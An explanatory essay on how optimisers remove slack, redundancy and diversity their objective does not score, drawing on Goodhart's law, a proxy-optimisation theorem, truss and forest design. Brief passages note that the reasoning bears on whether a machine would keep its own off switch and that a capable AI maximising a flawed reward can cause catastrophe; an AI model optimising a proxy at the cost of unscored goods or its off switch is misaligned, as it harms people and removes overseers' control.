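# How optimisation removes slack, redundancy and diversity that its objective does not score

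## Why an optimiser removes what its objective leaves out

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores best on some measure, called the *objective*. An engineer might search for the lightest bridge that will carry a given load, a company for the cheapest way to make a part, and a machine-learning program for the settings that produce the fewest errors. An *optimiser* is any process that repeatedly keeps what scores better, including natural selection, markets and yearly budget rounds as well as algorithms. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the process searches or selects. Choosing the best of ten thousand designs applies more pressure than choosing the best of ten.

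Most objectives are *proxies*, measures that stand in for what people want but leave part of it out, as test scores do for education. The missing part is often some form of protection, such as spare parts, reserves, backups or varied approaches. These use resources immediately but help only when something goes wrong or the world changes. If the objective includes the resources used but not the protection gained, removing the protection improves the score. This happens in bridge trusses, planned forests, simulated organisms, language-model training, a power grid and a government data store, and the same reasoning bears on whether a machine would keep its own off switch.

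The spare tyre is an everyday example. *Spare Me!* (2017), a release from the American motoring association AAA, found that 28% of that year's new models came without one as standard. Consumer Reports' *Some Newer Cars Are Missing a Spare Tire* puts the share at about 45% of the cars the organisation has tested since 2020. Regulators press manufacturers on fuel economy, and leaving out the tyre, wheel and jack removes 50 or 60 pounds of weight and saves the price of the parts. Most cars without a spare carry a sealant kit, which can seal a small puncture in the tread but not a cut sidewall. In one year, AAA went out to more than 450,000 members who had a flat tyre and no spare.

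*Redundancy* is having extra components that can take over when others fail, such as a spare tyre. *Slack* is capacity or resources that normal operation does not need, such as the twenty minutes a traveller leaves between two trains. *Exploration* means trying options other than the best one found so far, in order to find a better one, as when a family skips its favourite restaurant to test a new one. *Diversity* is the variety of designs, individuals or answers that a process keeps available. For example, a single disease is less likely to destroy the whole crop in an orchard with six kinds of apple than in an orchard with one.

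Slack, redundancy, exploration and diversity are *resilience measures* when someone keeps them to cope with failures or change. *Pruning* means removing a resilience measure because the objective includes its drawbacks but not its benefit.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending in 1971, but within a few years the relationship had broken down. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, one of those economists, concluded more generally that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now use *Goodhart's law* more broadly to mean that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimises it.

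In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that produce this result. They write G for the true goal and M for the measure.

The *regressional* variant needs only random error. If M equals G plus noise, the candidates with the highest M include those whose noise happened to be large, so their true value falls short of their score. This happens with every inexact measure, but the effect is usually mild because high scorers are still better on average than the rest. The essay *Constructing Goodhart* agrees that, with unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the best policy is to maximise the proxy as hard as possible. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a commentary on the fourfold scheme, denies that the regressional variant is Goodhart's law.

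The effect of selection also depends, however, on how the error is distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the tails of the goal and the error, meaning how common extreme values are in each. Where the goal has the heavier tail, hard selection stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, further selection first becomes useless and then does harm.

The *extremal* variant arises when selection reaches extreme cases where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. A model fitted to ordinary cases may leave out terms that are small there but large in extreme cases, or the relationship itself may change past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

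In the *causal* variant, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without improving learning. A developer who uses wind records to choose a site, then fills it with windmills, changes the wind there.

The *adversarial* variant involves other people with goals of their own. In the standard story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

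Pruning is mostly extremal, meaning that it happens when optimisation reaches designs unlike those for which the score was a good guide. Suppose that every car on the market carries a spare tyre by custom. Among those cars, lower weight comes from better materials and cleverer layout, so a buyer could rank cars by weight for years without going far wrong. But the ranking works only because all the cars have a spare, and for the same reason nobody could work out from these cars what a spare is worth. Once the search for lower weight reaches designs without a spare, some weight savings are real improvements and others are lost protection, and the score rises equally for both.

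Where ordinary designs all carry customary margins, score and worth agree until the search moves beyond designs with those margins. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point about complex systems, which people usually approximate from observations made before anyone has optimised them. Adversarial behaviour can add to the effect. A supplier who learns that a customer ranks bids by price has a reason to leave out a backup that the customer never inspects.

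### A model with a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that optimisation shrinks what the objective leaves out because the things people value compete for the same resources. Goodhart's law describes a measure ceasing to track a goal, but it does not by itself explain why the omitted part should shrink rather than stay the same.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. People want more of every attribute, and each has a minimum value. A cost function limits which combinations are possible. It rises whenever any attribute rises, so all the attributes count towards the same limit. The optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and moves the world between permitted states until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

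They prove (Theorem 1) that if the process settles at some final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value.

Suppose the optimiser has reached the highest proxy score available, but an attribute that the proxy omits is still above its minimum. Every attribute uses some of the budget, so lowering this one slightly frees some of the budget to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state is still within the budget, and its proxy score is higher because the increase raises the score and the cut doesn't affect it. This contradicts the assumption that the score was already the highest available. The optimiser can therefore finish only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

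Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is even harder.

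In this example, each attribute has a minimum of zero. Revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7. The squares of these values add up to 100, which uses the whole budget, and the state is worth 16. The optimiser then raises revenue and engagement together, taking equally from diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value | Scored units gained per unscored unit given up |
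|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 0.1 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows why true value rises and then falls. Because the budget uses squares, a small change to an attribute frees or uses resources in proportion to that attribute's current level. At the start, giving up a little diversity yields seven times as much revenue, so true value rises. At 5 each, the exchange is one for one and true value peaks at 20. Every trade after that lowers true value but still raises the proxy, so the optimiser keeps making them. The trade is worst between the final two rows, where the proxy rises by 1% and true value falls by about 12%.

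Someone who watched only the proxy would record an improvement at every step. The early improvements are real, which makes the proxy look trustworthy just before it fails. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a flawed reward brings about a catastrophe unless the reward specifies an enormous amount of information about what people want. Under some conditions, though, maximising a flawed reward still improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. In the table, it corresponds to stopping near the third row.

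### When a missing attribute does no harm

Theorem 1 rests on several assumptions, and an omitted attribute can survive if any of them fails. The attribute must use some of the shared budget, because otherwise removing it frees nothing that could raise the score. More of a scored attribute must always improve the proxy, however much there already is. The proxy must stay fixed, and the optimiser must run to the end. Many real processes stop well before then, and the theorem doesn't show how fast or in what order the omitted attributes fall.

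*Constructing Goodhart* adds two more exceptions, using the old story of a Soviet nail factory that officials judged by the number of nails it made. The first is that a proxy is safe for decisions that affect the goal only through the proxy. The number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to install, because machines affect the value of the output only through that number. It is a bad guide to the size of the mould, since a smaller mould yields more nails but worse ones. The second exception is that optimising a proxy need not do harm while all the measures can still improve together. A factory that makes giant useless nails can shrink its mould and gain in both number and quality. Harm becomes unavoidable once no measure can improve without another getting worse, and the starting state in the table is already at that point.

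Even when the omitted attributes fall to their floors, the result need not be bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it "may not even be suboptimal". To guarantee harm, they add the condition that, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. They then prove that, for any given level of true value, complete optimisation ends below that level if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

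In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth finds this condition unsatisfactory because it covers only cases where the floor is low enough, and floors may be high. It also excludes any scale of value that limits how bad things can get, although proxies plainly fail there too. Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, and a proxy that counts only happiness. Optimising the proxy completely leads to a total value of about 4.25. This is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each attribute, but a small gain for one that began with 2 of each, because beauty could fall only so far.

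Neth proposes a test of the starting point, called Actual Balance. Optimisation is sure to end in a loss if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worth less than the present one. The content example passes if it starts at 5 in everything, a state worth 20, because the best feasible state without diversity is worth 17.3. It fails if it starts from a state worth 16, but optimisation still does harm from there because it removes well-being along with diversity. Passing the test is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary.

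Removing the omitted attribute is sometimes the right outcome. If two attributes use the same resources per unit and the scored one is worth twice as much per unit, the proxy and true value are both highest when all the resources go to the scored attribute. The omission matters when the best state that the available resources allow includes some of what the proxy leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to forbid the optimiser to change anything the proxy omits, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true value. This can rule out worthwhile changes. In the content example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no budget for improvement, so true value stays at 16 when it could have reached 20. The second remedy is to keep revising the proxy so that it counts whatever currently adds the most value for the budget it uses. Neth objects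 that people would then have to measure every attribute and know its importance, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

### Why a reserve looks like waste

Neth more modestly suggests optimising the proxy, keeping a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse, and stopping when they get worse. This could work in the content example, since users might notice a duller feed and an unhappier community. It works badly for reserves, because removing one usually has no observable effect until a failure occurs. The basic model also contains no uncertainty, so a reserve has no purpose in it.

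Suppose a system earns 100 a year. Each year there is a 2% chance of a failure, which costs 500 without a spare part and nothing with one. The expected loss without the spare is 2% of 500, or 10 a year. The spare costs 3 a year. A design with the spare therefore earns 97 every year, while a design without it earns 90 on average, so the spare is worth having.

Suppose someone compares the two designs over five years. The design with the spare earns 485. The design without it earns 500 if no failure occurs, and the probability of that is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The worse design therefore wins about nine comparisons in ten, but it loses so badly in the tenth that its average is lower.

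Selection among many candidates makes this worse. If a hundred designs, half of them with the spare, are ranked by their earnings over the same five years, about 45 of the 50 without a spare will have had no failure and will fill the top of the table. An optimiser that keeps the best 40 will typically keep no design with a spare. A stricter cut does not help, because the highest possible score belongs to designs that had no spare and happened not to fail.

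The score in this example counts the full cost of every failure that happens. The problem is the *evaluation window*, the period or set of conditions over which the optimiser scores its candidates. With one trial of each design, the window would have to last 35 years before the design with the spare won more often than it lost. Averaging many trials is quicker. Across a hundred separate five-year trials of the design without the spare, enough failures would occur to put the design with the spare ahead about 99% of the time. But few organisations can run a hundred copies of a power station or a hospital.

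People who learn from experience have the same difficulty. After five years, nine out of ten operators who dropped the spare have only successes to learn from. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993), a paper on how organisations learn, describes a general tendency to overlook distant times, distant places and failures.

If the yearly chance of failure were below 0.6%, the spare would cost more than it saved, and an optimiser would be right to remove it. A record without failures is weak evidence that the risk is that low, because five years without a failure has a probability of about 98% when the yearly risk is 0.5% and about 90% when it is 2%. Slack also has drawbacks besides its cost. Levinthal and March report the argument for lean production that a stock of half-finished parts hides faults that would otherwise be found quickly. They think tight connections in a system make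 it easier to notice that something is wrong but harder to identify what it is.

### Three causes of pruning

Objectives miss the benefit of a resilience measure for three separate reasons, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

The objective may not score the benefit. Suppose the company judges the system above on running costs and books its failures to another account. The design with the spare then scores 3 worse per year in every trial, however long, so more testing cannot help. Theorem 1 describes this situation, with the spare as an omitted attribute and zero as its floor. To keep the spare, someone has to add its benefit to the objective or make the spare a fixed condition that the optimiser may not change.

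Elections may be an example. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending in the United States with election returns and found that voters reward the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness, although they estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in damage. A government that wants votes would then gain none by spending on preparedness.

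Later research disputes this picture of voters. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes work, including a study of referendums, in which people voted for prevention. It also notes that the earlier study inferred what voters want from their votes rather than asking them. When a 2023 survey asked people how to divide $100 million, the median answer gave 48% to preparedness, far more than the share the country spends. If the newer work is right, voters do value prevention, and something else explains the low spending, perhaps what officials expect voters to notice.

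A second cause is that the benefit falls outside the evaluation window. The objective would count it, but the failure or change that would reveal it does not happen during the evaluation, as in the five-year comparison. A longer window helps, and so does adding the rare conditions to the test, provided that someone has thought of them.

The benefit of a spare may also go to someone other than the operator. Suppose the failure still costs 500 in total, but the operator pays only 100 and customers bear the rest. The operator's expected loss without the spare is now 2 a year, less than the 3 that the spare costs. Even with perfect foresight and an unlimited window, the operator would still remove it. The operator would keep the spare if liability, a contract or regulation made it pay enough of the cost of a failure.

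*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) compares exploration with exploitation, the refinement of what an organisation already does well. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and tend to occur further from the people who make the decision. Organisations that learn from results therefore improve faster at exploitation than at exploration, and each improvement makes exploration look less attractive.

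March also built a simulation in which the benefit of diversity is delayed and shared by all members. Fifty members of an organisation hold beliefs about thirty yes-or-no questions. The organisation has an official set of beliefs, which it updates by learning from members who are right more often than the official view. Members in turn adopt the official beliefs, which helps them at once because those beliefs are more accurate than the average member's. But the organisation can learn only from members who disagree with it, so each member who conforms leaves it with less to learn from. Over 80 runs, organisations whose members conformed slowly ended up with more accurate beliefs than those whose members conformed fast.

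The causes can also combine, as they do for the spare tyre. A fuel-economy rating does not measure whether the driver can change a wheel, and most test drives finish without a puncture. After a puncture, the driver waits at the roadside, but the manufacturer has already saved the price of the tyre. Longer test drives would not help as long as the rating counts only fuel. Consumer Reports advises buyers to check for a spare in the showroom and to bargain for a lower price if there isn't one, which puts part of the cost back on the seller.

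## The lightest truss has no spare bars

A truss is a frame of straight bars that meet at joints, like the sides of many railway bridges. In the standard model, the joints turn freely and loads act only on the joints, so each bar is pulled or pushed along its length and never bends. We can then work out which bars an optimiser removes, and why, with a few lines of arithmetic.

A weight F hangs from a joint at a distance L from a wall, and three bars could connect the joint to the wall. One rises to the wall at 45°, one falls to it at 45°, and one runs horizontally between them. *Adaptive topology optimization of fail-safe truss structures* (Fairclough, He and colleagues, 2023) uses this truss to introduce the problem of designing for both low weight and survival after damage.

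### The minimum-material problem

A bar with cross-section a can carry a force of up to σa, where σ is the strength of the material per unit of area. The lightest design makes each bar only as thick as its force requires. A bar of length l that carries a force q therefore needs a volume of l|q|/σ, where |q| is the size of the force, whether it pulls or pushes. With m bars, the objective is to minimise

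l₁|q₁| + l₂|q₂| + … + lₘ|qₘ|

which is the total volume multiplied by σ.

The forces must also keep the truss still, so the bar forces and the load must cancel in each direction at every joint that can move. This gives two balance equations per free joint in a flat truss and three in a three-dimensional one. Mohr, Stein and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Topology Optimization of Truss with regard to Volume*, set out the problem as a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and conditions use only sums of multiples of the unknowns. The absolute values fit this form if one writes each force as a pull minus a push, neither of them negative.

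The three-bar truss has one free joint and therefore two equations. Only the two sloping bars can hold the weight up. The upper one pulls the joint up and towards the wall, and the lower one pushes it up and away from the wall. Because they slope at 45°, their forces must add up to √2 F, however they share the load. Each is √2 L long, so together they always use 2FL/σ of material. If their forces differ, the horizontal bar has to balance the joint horizontally, which takes extra material. The lightest design therefore gives the sloping bars equal forces and leaves out the horizontal bar.

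If a sloping bar then breaks, the weight falls, because the other sloping bar cannot support the weight alone. With a thick enough horizontal bar still in place, the truss could have held. The objective counts only that bar's volume, so optimisation removes the bar, just as it removes other attributes that a proxy omits and that use up a shared resource.

### No more bars than equations

The same thing happens in trusses of any size. If a design balances its load with more loaded bars than there are balance equations, then by linear algebra those bars can hold forces, not all zero, that cancel at every joint without any load. In the three-bar truss, a push of 1 in the horizontal bar and a pull of 1/√2 in each sloping bar cancel in this way.

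Adding or subtracting a multiple of this pattern leaves the load balanced. Until some bar's force reaches zero, the total material changes at a constant rate with the multiple, so if it rises in one direction, it falls in the other. In a direction where the total does not rise, at least one bar must be getting thinner, since otherwise the total would go up. Continuing in that direction until a bar's force reaches zero gives a design with one bar fewer that is no heavier. Repeating this step turns any optimum into one with no more bars than equations.

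Once no self-cancelling pattern remains, the balance equations allow only one set of forces. Engineers call such a structure *statically determinate*. The load has no second path, so losing any loaded bar brings the truss down. If the truss could still balance its load without that bar, the equations would have a second solution, with zero force in the bar.

This design has no slack in its bars either, because each is loaded to its strength limit. Mohr and colleagues note that designers often reduce the permitted stress by a safety factor such as 0.7. That makes every bar about 43% thicker but leaves the layout unchanged, so losing one bar would still make the truss collapse. Fairclough and colleagues compare optimal structures to the carriage in an 1858 poem by Holmes, which was equally strong in every part and fell apart all at once after a hundred years.

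Tyburec, Zeman and colleagues trace the main steps in the history of truss optimisation in *Modular-topology optimization with Wang tilings* (2020). In 1904 Michell described ideal layouts that can need infinitely many bars. In 1954 Sved showed that the lightest design for a single load is statically determinate. In 1964 Dorn, Gomory and Greenberg made the problem finite by fixing a set of joints and candidate bars, so that the calculation could remove bars by setting their thickness to zero.

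### When extra bars survive

By this argument, at least one optimum has no spare bars, but other designs may tie with it. Mohr and colleagues point out that a linear programme typically has many solutions of equal value. Any mixture of two tied designs is also optimal, and it may contain the bars of both. For example, one thick bar and eleven thin parallel bars with the same total cross-section use the same material to carry the same load. But even a small cost per bar for bolts, welding or inspection breaks the tie in favour of the single bar.

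The lightest design can also need more bars when the truss must carry different loads at different times. Suppose the three-bar truss must carry the weight F on some days and a horizontal outward pull of 2F on others. If the material can yield without breaking, the lightest design now uses all three bars and 3FL/σ of material. This design happens to have some redundancy, so it could still hold half the weight after losing one sloping bar, whereas the two-bar design could hold none.

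*On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads* (Kočvara, 2013) begins with a horizontal load whose best support is one horizontal bar. Any small vertical force makes that design unstable. Kočvara's method finds the slight turn of the load that does the most damage, adds the turned load to the list of loads and solves the problem again. After one addition, the worst turned load still produced 2.25 times the planned *compliance*, a measure of how far a structure gives under load. After the second, the design was robust by Kočvara's test. It had gained bars because the added loads required them, and the test did not include the loss of a bar.

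Limits on bar size are the remaining exception. Tyburec and colleagues design trusses from repeated modules, which forces certain bars to have equal thickness. Such designs are usually not statically determinate. A cap on thickness can have the same effect, but the extra bars need not be spares. If ten bars at their maximum thickness are just strong enough for a load, losing one leaves the truss with 10% less strength than it needs.

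### Kanno's nineteen bars

*Redundancy Optimization of Finite-Dimensional Structures* (Kanno, 2016) includes a flat truss with 19 candidate bars and 12 degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its joints can move. Each degree of freedom gives one balance equation. Constant horizontal forces act at one end, together with a vertical force of 10 kilonewtons times a *load factor*. Kanno fixed the volume of material and maximised the load factor, which leads to the same kind of linear programme. The conventional optimum was statically determinate, and removing any single bar made it unstable. Its redundancy, by Kanno's measure, was zero.

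Kanno then used the same volume to maximise the load factor after the worst possible loss of one bar. The new design reached 14.50, or about 145 kilonewtons, while a truss with 19 equally thick bars reached 6.72. For the worst possible loss of two bars, the figures were 6.55 and 3.05.

The redesigned trusses still had all 19 bars of the equal-bar truss, so the improvement came entirely from moving material between bars. The gain depends on the load. When Kanno applied growing horizontal forces instead, redesign raised the load factor from 5.79 to 7.28 with one bar lost and from 1.79 to 3.28 with two lost. Better designs may exist, since Kanno's method does not guarantee finding the best one.

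When the truss in the main example is designed for the loss of one bar, seven different losses are equally bad. Strengthening the truss against one of them would take material from the defence against another. The optimiser has again removed every surplus, but this time the objective included the loss of a bar.

### What a spare bar costs

Kanno compares trusses made with the same amount of material and shows how much load they can still carry after damage. Fairclough and colleagues instead fix the load and calculate how much more material a truss needs to survive losing a bar. They still minimise volume, but for each bar that might fail, they require the remaining bars to balance the load without exceeding their strength. The forces are calculated separately for each failure, using the same bar thicknesses. Because this protection is a *constraint*, a condition that every candidate design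 must meet, the optimiser cannot remove it to reduce weight.

Protecting the three-bar truss against the loss of one bar takes 5FL/σ of material, two and a half times as much as the unprotected design. If the lower bar fails, the upper bar must carry √2 F, which takes 2FL/σ, and the horizontal bar must carry F, which takes FL/σ. The lower bar must be as thick as the upper one in case the upper one fails, which takes another 2FL/σ.

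Much of this extra material is needed because there are so few bars. Suppose n equal parallel bars carry a load F and must still carry it after any one fails. The remaining n − 1 bars each need a cross-section of F/(σ(n − 1)), so all n bars together use n/(n − 1) times the material of a single bar with no backup. The factor is 2 for two bars and 1.1 for eleven.

The table adds a cost for each bar equal to 1% of the material in the single unprotected bar, which counts as 1.

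| Parallel bars | No fail-safe rule, material only | No fail-safe rule, with cost per bar | Must survive one loss, material only | Must survive one loss, with cost per bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 |

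Without the fail-safe rule, all the designs use the same amount of material, so the small cost per bar makes one bar the best choice. With the rule, eleven bars are cheapest at 1.21, about 20% more than the unprotected single bar. The calculation suits bars in tension. Thin bars buckle more easily under compression, so splitting a strut into many separate thin ones would cost more than the table shows.

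If the objective includes only the volume of material, with no penalty for each extra bar, the best number of bars has no upper limit and the extra material needed for protection shrinks towards zero. Fairclough and colleagues found this when they allowed bars to meet the wall at more and more points. The volume of the protected truss fell from 5FL/σ towards the unprotected 2FL/σ, and their extrapolation to infinitely many points came within 0.07% of the unprotected volume. Each thick bar had become a bundle of very thin bars that almost overlapped.

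A bundle of bars protects against a crack in one of them, but an explosion or a vehicle impact would destroy them all. The rule specified how many bars could fail but not how far apart they had to be, so the optimiser placed them almost no distance apart. *Simultaneous topology and fastener layout optimization of assemblies considering joint failure* (2020) reports the same result for the bolts and spot welds that hold parts together. Unless the designer sets a minimum distance, the optimiser meets the single-failure rule by placing fasteners on top of each other in pairs.

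Fairclough and colleagues therefore tried a different rule, in which all the bars that pass through a given circle fail together. They applied both rules to a square frame fixed along one side and loaded at a corner.

| Bars allowed in the square frame | Unprotected volume | Any one bar may fail | Any one circle may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbouring joints only | 24.0 | 39.8 (+66%) | 44.4 (+85%) |
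| Between any two joints | 21.9 | 25.6 (+17%) | 39.2 (+80%) |

When the designer has more freedom to place bars, protecting the truss against the loss of one bar takes only 17% more material. Most of that saving comes from bundling bars close together, because protecting against the loss of a small area still takes about 80% more. The extra material needed for redundancy therefore depends heavily on which failures the designer plans for.

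A designer can also put the benefit of redundancy into the objective. *A review & critique of optimal fail-safe structural design* (Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby, 2025) describes work by da Silva and colleagues that minimises construction cost plus the expected cost of failure, including a chance that parts fail for reasons outside the usual calculation, such as human error. The best truss is statically determinate when that chance is small and has redundant bars when it is large. In one example, construction cost rose by 2% for a chance of 0.001 and to 3.77 times its original level for a chance of 0.1. The method avoids paying for protection that is not worth its price, but someone has to estimate the probability of errors that nobody has yet noticed.

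### Damage that is not on the list

A fail-safe constraint covers only the kinds of damage that the designer lists. Long lists take a lot of computation. Fairclough and colleagues solved a problem with 16,290 possible bars and 16,291 damage cases by starting with a few cases and adding others only when the current design failed them. A simpler approach is to shorten the list. *A 140 line MATLAB code for topology optimization problems with probabilistic parameters* (2025) describes a beam optimised for its average compliance over 60 damage cases. The average was 380 over those cases but 491 over all possible ones, so the short list made the damaged beam look considerably stiffer than it was.

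The beam is an example of *topology optimisation*, in which a computer distributes material within a solid region instead of choosing among bars. The usual fail-safe version removes a square patch of material at one place after another and optimises for the worst result. Hamann and Kriegesmann (2026), in *Fail-safe topology optimization using artificial neural networks*, tested designs made this way against a different kind of damage, the removal of a whole branch or junction. In 247 cases, about 5% of the test set, the fail-safe design did worse than the ordinary design for the same task. In some of these cases, the damage was closer to the load than the optimisation had allowed for. In others, a branch ran between two neighbouring patches, so no single patch had removed it completely.

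The protection thus usually, but not always, carried over to damage it was not designed for. Hamann and Kriegesmann also trained a neural network to turn ordinary designs into fail-safe ones. After a further optimisation step, the network's designs had a median compliance 85% higher than the conventional fail-safe designs under patch damage, but only 9% higher under branch damage. Much of the conventional designs' advantage therefore came from being tested on the damage they were built for.

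Another approach limits how much material can gather in any one area, without listing possible damage. This forces the design to use many thinner members. In 44 test problems, Hamann and Kriegesmann found that this method generally did better than their network when whole branches failed, but much worse when square patches failed. It also needed careful tuning for each problem, and no single setting worked well across the whole set.

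The list can also omit partial damage. In *On stress-constrained fail-safe structural optimization considering partial damage*, Dou and Stolpe (2021) studied designs in which no part may exceed a stress limit after damage. A bar that has lost 99% of its thickness can require a heavier truss than a bar that has been removed entirely, because the remaining sliver still stretches with its neighbours and exceeds the limit. Whiteside and colleagues suspect that such rules are too strict, since a structure can often lose the sliver too without collapsing.

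The reviewers are more concerned about sudden damage. All the fail-safe optimisation tools they reviewed calculate forces as if the structure were at rest. When a bar breaks suddenly, the structure swings past its new resting position, and the remaining bars briefly carry more load than the calculation predicts. A truss that passes the test for losing any one bar may therefore still collapse if one breaks suddenly.

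## A forest planned for the fires that were expected

A fail-safe truss withstands the damage on its designer's list but may collapse under other damage. The same can happen when the designer replaces the list with probabilities. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use that phrase for systems tuned to perform well despite particular hazards. These systems cope with those hazards but have what the paper calls "hypersensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations".

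Carlson and Doyle's example is a forest in which a planner decides where to plant trees and where to leave firebreaks, strips of empty land that fire cannot cross. Firebreaks produce no timber, so an optimiser that counted only planted trees would remove them all. Their objective also subtracts the expected loss from fire, so the optimiser keeps a firebreak where the planner's forecast implies that it will save more timber than could be grown on it. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not a realistic account of any forest.

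### Trees, sparks and empty land

The forest is a square grid, and each cell holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, that tree burns along with every tree connected to it by a chain of neighbouring trees. The planner does not know where the spark will land but has a map of the probabilities, based for instance on past fires. The objective is the *yield*, the average share of the grid that still holds trees after the spark.

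If the planner plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until they fill about 59% of a large grid. Around that density, one connected mass of trees begins to stretch across the whole forest, so planting more lowers the yield, which falls towards zero as the grid fills.

Carlson and Doyle instead added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, this produced yields above 0.9. The trees formed compact patches with firebreaks around them, and the patches were smaller where sparks were more common.

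### How large each patch should be

In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) derive the best patch sizes mathematically. They replace the grid with continuous land with total area 1. At a position r, the probability of a spark per unit of area is p(r), and the patch that contains r has area s(r). A spark at r burns the whole patch, so a unit of land at r adds p(r)s(r) to the expected loss.

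Each unit length of firebreak reduces the yield by an amount a. A square patch of area s has a boundary of length 4√s. It shares each side with a neighbour, so its share of the firebreaks is 2√s. For other shapes, this length is multiplied by a factor g, which is close to 1. The patch's firebreaks therefore reduce the yield by 2ag√s, or 2ag/√s per unit of its area.

At each position, the planner wants the patch size that minimises the sum of the two costs:

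p(r)s(r) + 2ag/√s(r)

Making the patch slightly larger increases the first cost at a rate of p(r) and reduces the second at a rate of ag/s(r)^(3/2). The best size is the one at which these rates are equal, which gives s(r) = [ag/p(r)]^(2/3). Newman and colleagues solve the problem for any number of dimensions d:

s(r) = [ag/p(r)]^(d/(d+1))

A forest on flat land has d = 2, and a single row of trees has d = 1.

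In two dimensions, land with a thousandth of the spark risk gets patches 100 times as large (1,000^(2/3)). The formula also implies that, in risky and safe areas alike, the planner spends twice as much on firebreaks as the forest is expected to lose to fire, so this optimiser clearly doesn't treat all protection as waste.

### When the sparks move

Suppose sparks are a thousand times as common in the western half of a forest as in the eastern half, and firebreaks cost just enough that the planner makes each western patch 0.1% of the forest. Each eastern patch then covers 10%, so there are 500 patches in the west and five in the east. For the same spending on firebreaks, the planner could have divided the whole forest into about 300 equal patches of 0.33% each.

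| Where the spark lands | Expected loss, planned forest | Expected loss, equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast, 99.9% of the time in the west | 0.11% | 0.33% |
| Anywhere with equal probability | 5.05% | 0.33% |
| Forecast reversed, 99.9% of the time in the east | 10% | 0.33% |

When the forecast is right, the planned forest loses a third as much as the forest with equal patches. If sparks become equally likely everywhere, it loses 15 times as much. Even a small error is enough to make the equal patches do better. The east is forecast to get 0.1% of the sparks, and the planned forest does worse once the true share exceeds about 2.3%.

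Leaving the east with so few firebreaks was correct by the objective, because more of them would have cost more than the value of the timber they were expected to save. If the forecast comes from past fires, the record of those fires is the evaluation window, and it would not cover a change in the climate or a new campsite in the east.

Carlson and Doyle describe a similar result in their own model. When sparks fall evenly on a forest planned for an uneven pattern, large fires become more frequent than small ones, because large patches have more area for a spark to hit. Their planned forest is also sensitive to construction mistakes. One tree growing in a firebreak can connect two patches, whereas a small change to a randomly planted forest makes little difference to its fires.

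Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, point out that a system can stay close to its optimum if it keeps adapting and its hazards change slowly enough. A planner who cut new firebreaks as the spark map changed could keep up with gradual changes but not a sudden one.

### Large fires under a correct forecast

Very large fires occur in the planned forest even when the forecast is exactly right. In the example above, about one fire in a thousand starts in the east and burns a hundred times the usual area. With a smoother spark map, fire sizes cover a whole range and follow a *power law*, in which multiplying the size by a given factor always divides the frequency by another fixed factor.

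If spark risk falls away from a central peak in a bell curve, each halving of the risk marks off another ring of land of equal area. Each ring receives half as many sparks as the ring inside it, and by the formula its patches are 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, times larger. Every 1.6-fold increase in fire size therefore halves the frequency. Fires at least ten times as large are about 32 times rarer, which corresponds to an exponent of −3/2. Newman and colleagues confirmed this exponent in simulations on a grid of 128 by 128 cells.

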